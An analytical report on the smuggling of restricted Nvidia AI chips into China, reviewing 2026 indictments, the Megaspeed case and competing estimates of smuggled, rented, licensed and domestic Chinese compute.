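On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers equipped with the B300, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China. At the usual eight chips per server, that is 592 chips, or roughly 1,200 H100e or more. The quantity is small, but the defendants include Super Micro employees and a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan, whom prosecutors call the "central figure," according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). This is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. If the charges hold up, at least one diversion began much closer to Nvidia than Huang's remark about distant customers suggests.

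In Operation Gatekeeper, investigators found a smuggling network inside the United States. The Wire China notes that the Justice Department revealed the operation on December 8, 2025, the same day President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. According to the department, the network exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, and a Houston company and its owner had already pleaded guilty. Prosecutors allege that workers at a US warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabeled the goods "SANDKYAN," a nonexistent brand. That label would have given customs officers no reason to suspect that the goods were subject to export controls.

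Singapore has investigated suspicious server sales as possible fraud. When one investigation became public in March 2025, Fortune quoted law minister K. Shanmugam as saying the servers "may contain Nvidia chips." The chief executive of Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company, is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty, according to Grunewald. Aperia was one of the first companies in Southeast Asia to become an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, a status that publicly signals Nvidia's approval. Nvidia presumably knew Aperia better than it knows most of the companies that end up with its chips.

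### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, which rents out computing power from Singapore, became an Nvidia Cloud Partner. From its launch in 2023 through November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion. Crypto News Navigator traces these figures to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records and reports that more than half of the chips were from the Blackwell generation, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Megaspeed leased much of its capacity to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals are generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

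There were early reasons to wonder who was behind Megaspeed. Its imports were worth many thousands of times its cash on hand, Thairath Online reports, and it did not explain where the money came from. Alibaba reportedly lent it funds and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited the Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China. But Nvidia's compliance team had found Megaspeed to be wholly owned and operated from outside China, with no Chinese shareholders, a spokesman said in The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Nvidia employees had visited that same week and found "no evidence of diversion."

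The Commerce Department began its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring raised concerns, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel told lawmakers US authorities had asked for records on Megaspeed in late 2024. BIS requested a much broader set of sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June.

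Nvidia stresses that it did so voluntarily. Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and Nvidia says BIS never sent an "is informed" letter about it. So for about half a year after the first request, investigators suspected a customer that Nvidia could still legally supply. It is also unclear how much Nvidia knew. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) cites a summary by the Republican majority of a House committee, which says Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Megaspeed had bought, what due diligence Nvidia had done or why it stopped selling to Megaspeed. Huang has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former head of Megaspeed whom US officials suspect of spying for China, but denies giving her confidential information.

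In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and located about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips, leaving 50,000 (37 percent) unaccounted for. Nvidia had told officials that it visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Huang said the company had "counted every one." Nvidia has not said how many it found at the additional sites. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

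An audit did not account for the 50,000 chips, but there is no proof that they went to China. They could have been in newly delivered servers held in storage, as Nvidia's later statement implies. But a successful second count does not show where the chips were during the first, and the dummy servers in the Super Micro case are a reason to ask how Nvidia verified what it counted. If all 50,000 did reach China, they would outnumber the roughly 40,000 H200s that Grunewald estimates have entered the mainland legally since December 2025.

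A larger allegation has less support. Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information, a technology news site, that she helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how many of those, if any, were Megaspeed's.

The investigation damaged Megaspeed's business well before anyone faced charges. Bridge Data Centers, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, ended Megaspeed's contract at its Malaysian site and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another tenant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. That capacity would power about 50,000 chips at about 1.4 kilowatts each, the rate implied by the figures for Thailand. Singapore has confirmed that it is examining whether Megaspeed broke local laws.

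On December 8, 2026, US prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Super Micro case when they announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, alongside Liaw and Chang (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China and used his own companies as a front. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Scribner reports that the department considers Shao and Chang fugitives, which leaves Liaw, an American citizen, as the only one of the three awaiting trial (*DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026).

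According to KSL's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, the indictment describes Megaspeed as a company that presents itself as a lawful cloud provider while helping to divert Nvidia technology to China. Megaspeed, which is not a defendant, has said it is conducting an internal inquiry and runs a "legitimate and lawful business." The charges do not accuse Nvidia, Jensen Huang or Alice Huang of wrongdoing.

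The new charges do not establish what happened to the 50,000 chips. They partly concern an order for more than 1,000 servers that Liaw allegedly wanted to place through a Japanese company. At eight chips per server, that order would include more than 8,000 chips, which might not appear in import figures based on Malaysian and Indonesian records.

### What brought the schemes to light

According to Inquisitr's account of the indictment, Super Micro's compliance staff flagged Megaspeed, and the server maker placed a hold on it around late February 2025, months before Nvidia did. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Liaw allegedly asked Sun to order through the Japanese company instead, and wrote in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer. In July, after Nvidia's ban, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order another 256 servers quickly. The hold on Megaspeed could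 not stop an order placed under another company's name, especially if a co-founder of Super Micro was helping to place it.

Of the schemes described here, Megaspeed's is the one where it is clearest how the inquiry began. Commerce's monitoring prompted it before either company's controls had stopped sales. Journalists then used customs data to establish how much Megaspeed had imported. In the Super Micro case, much of the evidence that prosecutors have made public consists of the participants' messages and the recording of the sticker swap. Unlike invoices and end-user statements, such evidence can show what a defendant knew.

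Prosecutors have less evidence when the people involved are more discreet, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless smugglers. They are also little help in estimating how often inspectors have been fooled without anyone finding out.

### What public trade records show

Trade and procurement records provide evidence that does not depend on prosecutors or on Nvidia. C4ADS (2026) searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, about as much as one eight-chip server at Megaspeed's prices, so the 50 shipments probably contained about 400 chips.

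C4ADS also found purchases of restricted chips in Chinese government documents. Between July 2025 and January 2026, universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of them for $1.7 million. One buyer, a state institute under China's industry ministry, bought four A100s for a communications platform. The chips were often part of large orders for many products, and the suppliers were often regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products. These contracts show that restricted chips are on sale inside China, but not when or how they got there. The A100 was legal to export until October 2022, so some of the A100s may have entered the country lawfully.

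C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow. The 50 shipments are worth about half a percent of the sum alleged in the Super Micro case. They amount to roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents. The method can find only chips that someone named in a document, so it misses goods that smugglers relabel, as prosecutors allege happened in the Houston case. Larger operations also have more reason to hide what they ship, so the records are better evidence of which routes smugglers use than of how many chips they move.

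## How many chips have been smuggled into China?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because analysts have to infer the total from the parts of the trade that come to light.

The number of smuggled chips can be estimated at two points. The first is when someone diverts them from the legal supply chain, which may leave traces in indictments, audits and customs records. The second is when someone in China takes delivery, usually from a dealer who has to advertise to find customers. Epoch AI made a separate estimate at each point. Both estimates cover the same chips, so they should roughly agree and should not be added together.

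### Counting the chips that leave

For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI collected allegations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Two cases make up 89 percent of that: the servers in the Super Micro prosecution and the chips Nvidia's first audit could not find at Megaspeed.

Some of these chips may never have reached China. The Super Micro indictment gives an explicit figure only for servers worth $510 million, though it also says that most of the $2.5 billion order went there. Epoch AI therefore lets the diverted amount vary between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed it allows anything from none of the 50,000 chips to all of them. It then takes off about another 20 percent, since some reports may be false or exaggerated. With the midpoint of each range, the calculation is:

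(75% × 141,000) + (50% × 111,000) + 30,000 from all other cases ≈ 191,000

191,000 × 80% ≈ 153,000 H100e.

Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation instead of midpoints, drawing a random value for each uncertain input, calculating the total, and repeating this many times to get a range of results. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100e diverted, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The median detection rate was 24.5 percent, which implies that about 130,000 H100e of detected diversion arrived in China.

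### How much smuggling goes undetected?

The last step is to divide the 130,000 H100e detected by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled compute that has surfaced in an indictment, an investigation or the press. The total depends heavily on this rate.

| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | 217,000 |
| 80% | 163,000 |

The main text of Epoch AI's report gives a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. The footnote is probably closer to what the simulation used. The median detection rate is 24.5 percent, which is the geometric mean of 10 and 60. The median would equal the geometric mean in a lognormal distribution, the lopsided curve that Epoch AI also uses for the number of dealers. For 10 and 80, the median would be 28 percent. Using the narrower range has little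 effect on the median estimate of the total, but it makes a total as low as 163,000 less likely.

The middle value rests on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25 and 33 percent. Epoch AI considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling. Detecting chip smuggling is much easier than intercepting it because smugglers leave invoices and bank transfers, so catching one repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Malaysia stopped a shipment of AI servers declared as electric components. The servers were worth less than half a percent of the sum in the Super Micro case, which investigators reconstructed mostly after the fact.

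A detection rate of 80 percent would be plausible if a few giant schemes, which are hard to hide, accounted for most of the smuggling. One order for $120 million of servers was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation. But more allegations have come out since April 2026. The largest, which Grunewald relays from press reports, is that Alice Huang helped bring in 240,000 banned chips. They were worth at least $7.5 billion, or about $31,000 each, so they cannot have been mainly old, cheap models. If the allegation is true and most of the chips arrived before 2026, they alone exceed the total that an 80 percent detection rate implies.

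The case for a rate near 10 percent is that investigations take a long time to become public. Epoch AI notes that the indictment in the Super Micro case came long after BIS put a hold on shipments to the buyer. Other investigations may be between those two stages now. But at Epoch AI's average of 1.4 H100e per smuggled chip, a total of 1.3 million H100e would mean more than 900,000 chips. At a black-market price of around $50,000 each, Chinese buyers would have paid some $46 billion for them in two years. They spent almost $18 billion on the H20, the chip that Nvidia could legally sell them for most of that time. A total that high is possible, but it would make smuggling the main way China buys American chips.

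### Counting the chips on sale in China

The resale estimate starts with the number of dealers. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell them. Sales per dealer are much harder to establish. Many had only dozens of chips, but one described customers who ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another mentioned a single order of 2,000.

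For 2024, Epoch AI adopted ranges from CNAS: 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips, so a simplified version gives

75 × 1,560 = 117,000 chips.

Some end users arrange their own imports and never deal with this market. Epoch AI assumes that 57 to 96 percent of smuggled chips go through dealers, with a median of 82 percent, which raises the total to

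117,000 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips.

A handful of very large dealers would push this figure higher, since one who sells 12,000 chips sells nearly as many as eight typical dealers. The Financial Times reported that one such dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips between April and July 2025, while the United States was restricting the H20. For those months, Epoch AI allowed for dealers selling at a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year. It also widened its range for the number of dealers in 2025 to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters had counted them.

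Epoch AI's simulation also assumes that dealers share the ups and downs of the market but differ from one another. Treating their sales as independent would make the total look far more certain than it is, because good and bad years would cancel out across 75 dealers, while assuming that all dealers sold the same uncertain amount would make the range far too wide. The simulation produced an estimate of about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

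### Why the combined figure is close to the higher estimate

Epoch AI gave the diversion estimate more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. Yet the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure. This is a side effect of averaging two distributions that both have a long tail of very high values.

An invented example shows how averaging two estimates can raise the median. If two methods each give 300,000, 600,000 or 1.8 million with equal probability, the median of each is 600,000. Averaging a random result from one with a random result from the other gives nine equally likely outcomes, with a median of 1.05 million. The median rises because a high result pulls the average up much more than a low result pulls it down. Extreme totals also become rarer, since both methods have to give an extreme result.

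The second effect explains why the combined interval starts at 290,000, above the lower bound of either estimate. That extra precision is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated, but the methods partly rely on the same press reports, and a few cases appear in both. If Epoch AI had treated each simulated result as a possible answer, without averaging, the interval would have started between 180,000 and 230,000 and ended between 1.6 and 2.3 million. That interval would probably reflect the evidence more fairly.

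### How far do other estimates agree?

In a June 2025 CNAS report, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. They simulated two pathways. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy large volumes directly from server makers and send some of the chips on to China. The second pathway closely resembles what US officials suspect Megaspeed of doing.

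ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended the series to 2025 with a similar simulation. Epoch AI dates this work to April 2025, but it must be from 2026, since it accounts for the Super Micro indictment. That single indictment raised its median estimate for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

The table follows Epoch AI's comparison. Figures are medians in thousands, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

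| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136 (17–772) | – | 169 (66–440) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216 (123–388) | 280 (110–751) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103 (13–599) | – | 159 (64–419) |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312 (176–565) | 480 (189–1,289) |
| H100e, both years | – | 452 (194–1,300) | 663 (294–1,593) |

ChinaTalk's two-year total includes the 2024 figure from CNAS, but counts each of those chips as a full H100e. Epoch AI converts them to fewer H100e because about a third of the chips in the CNAS estimate were older A100s. The estimates are closer on the number of chips than on their computing power, and most of the disagreement for 2025 is about how many were from the newer Blackwell generation, which Epoch AI assumes made up about half. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips grew by two thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their combined computing power tripled.

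The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three estimates are related. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS. Epoch AI also took its ranges for dealers and sales from CNAS, and thanks the people who produced both earlier estimates for their feedback. All three depend on a small set of newspaper investigations, so if reporters misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the error would affect every column of the table. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025, which fits Epoch AI's median of 466,000 but repeats an existing estimate rather than adding new evidence.

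In CNAS's own online search, the listings that stated their stock offered an average of about 1,200 chips in servers or 400 as separate cards. If these averages held across all 132 listings, around 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. Several brokers could easily advertise the same servers, and sellers can attract customers by claiming a large stock.

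### A check from customs data

Customs statistics provide a more independent test. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smuggling could well produce such a gap. An exporter in Malaysia has to disguise restricted servers, but the importer has much less to hide from Chinese customs because China does not ban their sale.

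At $31,000 per chip, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips. If importers declared black-market prices of around $50,000, the number would be closer to 64,000. Either figure fits well within Epoch AI's total, with other routes supplying the rest. Both are harder to reconcile with a detection rate of 80 percent, which would put the total at only about 115,000 chips. Malaysia would then account for more than half of them, and possibly nearly all.

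Legal trade can also produce a gap between two countries' customs records. If a Malaysian factory sends ordinary servers to China through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. The customs data are therefore evidence of large-scale smuggling, but they don't prove it.

### What do black-market prices say about scarcity?

Epoch AI's range of 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price doesn't show how widely markups vary between deals. One broker charged a markup of 106 percent on servers that sold for $103 million, and another charged 28 percent on servers that sold for $230 million.

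The deals look more alike when compared by price per chip. The first buyer paid roughly $51,500 per H100, including the chip's share of the server, and the second paid $47,900. In a third deal, 2,400 H100s sold for $120 million, or $50,000 each. The markups differ mainly because the first broker's chips normally sold for about $25,000 each and the second's for $37,500. Three deals are a small sample, but they suggest that H100s had a going rate in China and that brokers competed with one another.

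If dealers can bring in more stock, competition pushes the price of smuggled chips down toward what the dealers spend on shell companies, bribes and shipping, plus compensation for the risk of arrest. The premium then reflects the cost of smuggling as much as the shortage of chips, and even a doubled price is compatible with plentiful supply for anyone willing to pay it. CNAS cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is hard to explain if China was desperately short of them.

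What buyers will pay also depends on the alternatives. China's H20 purchases of almost $18 billion came to about 220,000 H100e, or $82,000 per H100e. A smuggled H100 at $50,000, double its normal price, still provided raw computing power more cheaply. A company that wanted to train models therefore had good reason to turn to the black market even though it could buy H20s legally. Smuggled H100s compare much less favorably for inference, where the H20's fast memory matters more. This may explain Epoch AI's observation that demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall after the United States lifted its H20 restriction in July 2025.

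### Does Nvidia accept that smuggling is large?

For years Nvidia denied that there was any evidence of diversion, and Jensen Huang was still denying it in May 2025, Grunewald notes. He dropped the denial when he testified to the Senate in December 2026, as Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), but he has not said how many chips were smuggled. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, calls his answers on quantities "evasive and noncommittal" and adds that Huang said he became aware of possible smuggling around 2025. In his written statement, Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China.

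The record contradicts the earlier denial. By May 2025, several newspapers had interviewed Chinese dealers, and Singapore had charged three men over suspicious server sales. This was evidence of smuggling, though it did not prove a particular total.

Nvidia has a better argument about proof, because very little of the 282,000 H100e in Epoch AI's database rests on an admission of guilt. One company, Hao Global, accepted a plea deal over 1,776 H100s that are believed to have reached China. The $510 million worth of Super Micro servers that prosecutors explicitly trace to China would add about 29,000 H100e. Nvidia also says it has now identified substantially all of Megaspeed's chips. If that is right and none of them left for China, the midpoint estimate of diversion above falls by a little under a third, from 153,000 to about 109,000 H100e.

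That would still leave several hundred thousand H100e at a detection rate of 25 percent. The resale estimate would hardly change, because it comes from dealers inside China, regardless of who supplied them. To bring the total down to tens of thousands, Nvidia would have to show that most of these dealers had few real chips to sell. It has not published such evidence, although its location software might eventually provide some.

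### Estimates that include 2026

Epoch AI's figures stop at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip supply chains, has since published a higher number. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, not counting models Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, which assumes one kilowatt per chip. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which allows for cooling and the rest of the server, the total is closer to 1.1 million.

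SemiAnalysis compares the chips that leave factories with those in known data centers outside China, and finds that many are missing. This method can catch schemes that no reporter or prosecutor has noticed, but any data center the firm overlooks inflates its estimate of smuggling. Epoch AI, as cited by ChinaTalk, counted about 20 million H100e worldwide, so overlooking 5 percent of them would make a million H100e look smuggled. The firm sells its detailed data to subscribers, and outsiders cannot easily check how complete its count is.

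Some of the evidence comes from public trade data. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. The paper explains that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's data and an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which China may legally buy. However, the value per unit in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade jumped in 2026 to between $350,000 and $450,000, far more than ordinary servers cost.

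Nanos and colleagues value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. If most were Blackwells, they would amount to roughly 450,000 to 550,000 H100e, about as much as Epoch AI estimates for all of 2025. Adding these chips to Epoch AI's median for the two previous years brings the total to almost 700,000 chips, which would draw a little under one gigawatt. SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts is about 50% higher, but Epoch AI's interval is wide enough to include it.

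The flow through Southeast Asia may have fallen sharply since then. After Washington announced its new license requirements in November 2026, Nvidia reportedly asked the companies that build its servers to stop sending them to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. But Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source of smuggled chips is re-export from the United States, which this halt would not affect.

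## What other sources of compute does China have?

Smuggled chips provide a minority of the compute that Chinese companies use. These companies also rent chips in other countries, buy some American chips legally and run a growing number of Chinese ones. ChinaTalk estimated how much each source contributed through roughly the end of 2025.

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
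| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

On these figures, smuggling accounts for 16 percent of the total. Epoch AI puts the share at a third, partly because it leaves out rented chips. Adding ChinaTalk's million rented H100e to Epoch AI's total would reduce the share of its 660,000 smuggled H100e to a little over a fifth.

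A second ChinaTalk analysis, based on the work that Chinese AI models do, also estimated 2.8 million H100e, but its author admits to a good deal of guesswork. An official Chinese speech provides a better check. It put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If that figure is for 16-bit operations, as is usual in China, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, compared with ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million without rented chips.

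### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad from cloud companies and use them remotely. Megaspeed was one of these cloud companies. The biggest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute is the size of a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the American company Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Alibaba and Tencent have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies also rent from data centers in the United States and Europe.

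Renting chips was generally legal for Chinese companies until November 2026, because US license requirements applied to shipping or transferring a chip, and a rented chip stays where it is and keeps the same owner. Buying chips for a foreign subsidiary still required a license, because the requirement also covers Chinese companies abroad. Alibaba's Singapore office, for example, needed a license to buy an H100 but not to rent one.

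The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called it logically inconsistent to ban the sale of chips while letting anyone rent their computing power. It also warned that if Washington restricted only rentals in foreign data centers, Chinese companies might rent from American ones instead. In November 2026, BIS brought remote use of chips under its rules, and ABC News reports that overseas data centers with Chinese customers must now identify their end users.

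Renting compute gives a Chinese company less control than owning it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* notes that customers often share capacity with others and have to wait until the operator deploys it. An operator can also lose its supplier, as Megaspeed did when Nvidia stopped selling to it, and a change in American law can end the rental. The operator also has physical access to the machines that hold the customer's data and model weights. A company may accept that risk for a chatbot, but a military would have good reason to refuse it.

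The delay in sending data over long distances doesn't seem to prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk thinks it might. During training, the chips exchange data mainly with one another, inside a data center. The company has to send the training data there once and fetch the weights at the end. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under half an hour. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle.

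Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute China rents. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of 9 million. The upper bound is hard to believe, since it is almost half of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counted worldwide. The lower bound is plausible. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would equal about 240,000 H100e if half were Blackwells worth 2.5 H100e each and the rest were worth one each. Even if Megaspeed did not rent out all of them, two or three providers of its size could account for the lower bound.

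### Licensed chips and Beijing's import curbs

American companies have legally sold China about 460,000 H100e since 2020. Each time Washington tightened its limits, Nvidia designed a chip that stayed just inside them. These are ChinaTalk's estimates, rounded:

| Chip | Sold in China until | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
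| Nvidia H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD chips | – | 35,500 | 22,000 |

The A800 and H800 were about as fast as the A100 and H100 at arithmetic but had slower connections to other chips, because the 2022 rules also limited connection speed. For the H20, Nvidia cut arithmetic speed and kept the fast memory. The Institute for Progress found that the H20 has a 20 percent advantage over the H100 in inference. At that rate, 1.5 million H20s can do as much inference as 1.8 million H100s, which is eight times their H100e value.

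H20 sales in China collapsed in the spring of 2025. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s there in the quarter that ended that July. Once Washington allowed sales again, Beijing began to discourage purchases.

In January 2026 the United States began to consider applications to sell the H200 to China case by case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, for example, an independent laboratory has to test every shipment and the applicant has to list any remote users in China. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, so the ten could have bought up to a million.

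Very few of those chips reached the mainland. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Grunewald's November estimate of 40,000 in all is consistent with later reports that several internet companies had obtained 10,000 each. That total is about 6 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025.

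Nvidia's accounts suggest that it sold somewhat more. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026, reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At $34,000 each, that is about 70,000 chips. Some were presumably still outside the mainland. Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips to China but did not explain why.

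Many more chips may be waiting in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) puts the number at about 600,000, citing two people familiar with the matter. At the same price, these chips would be worth some $20 billion, more than eight times the sales that Kress reported, so either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the number is too high. Hong Kong cannot power the licensed chips that have to stay there, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 600,000 chips would need 840 megawatts.

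The usual explanation is that Beijing does not want Chinese companies to depend more on American technology, even though those companies want the chips. The Council on Foreign Relations argued instead, in December 2025, that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. But Washington then offered the far more powerful H200, and Beijing still held most of them back. Unless Beijing was holding out for Blackwells, this is better evidence of a policy of self-reliance than of a negotiating tactic.

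Beijing also gave up less by refusing the H200 while Chinese companies could rent Blackwells abroad. The new limits on remote access may change that. If Beijing released all 600,000 chips, they would add more compute than all of China's legal imports to date.

### How many chips can Huawei make?

Huawei's Ascend chips make up more than three quarters of the Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's estimate. The other suppliers include Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, with about 70,000 H100e, and Cambricon, with 44,000.

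Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), almost as much as ChinaTalk's figure for all Chinese chips made in earlier years. But Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100e in 2026, so Huawei's output will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

In practice the gap is probably wider, because H100e measures a chip's theoretical performance. The Council on Foreign Relations cites researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, who found that an Ascend 910C achieves 60 percent of an H100's performance, compared with 77 percent in ChinaTalk's conversion. Software is one reason. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep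 training their models on Western chips whenever they can get them.

Huawei designs the Ascend but depends on other companies to make its two main parts. The logic die, which does the arithmetic, now comes mostly from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The memory stacks beside it have come mostly from abroad.

US and allied controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes with older machines, which is slower and causes more defects. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips.

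Defects are especially costly for large dies. If they are spread evenly, the share of dies without any is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the die. The Ascend 910C uses two dies of about 665 square millimeters, and the newer Ascend 950 uses two of about 400. With an invented rate of 0.2 defects per square centimeter:

- 910C: e^(−0.2 × 6.65) = 26 percent of dies work
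- 950: e^(−0.2 × 4.00) = 45 percent of dies work

The smaller die yields 1.7 times as much working silicon from the same wafer. This probably explains why Huawei's newest chip has less processing power than the one it replaces.

SMIC limits the quality of Huawei's Ascend chips more than their number. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that a third of that would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. It identified high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottleneck.

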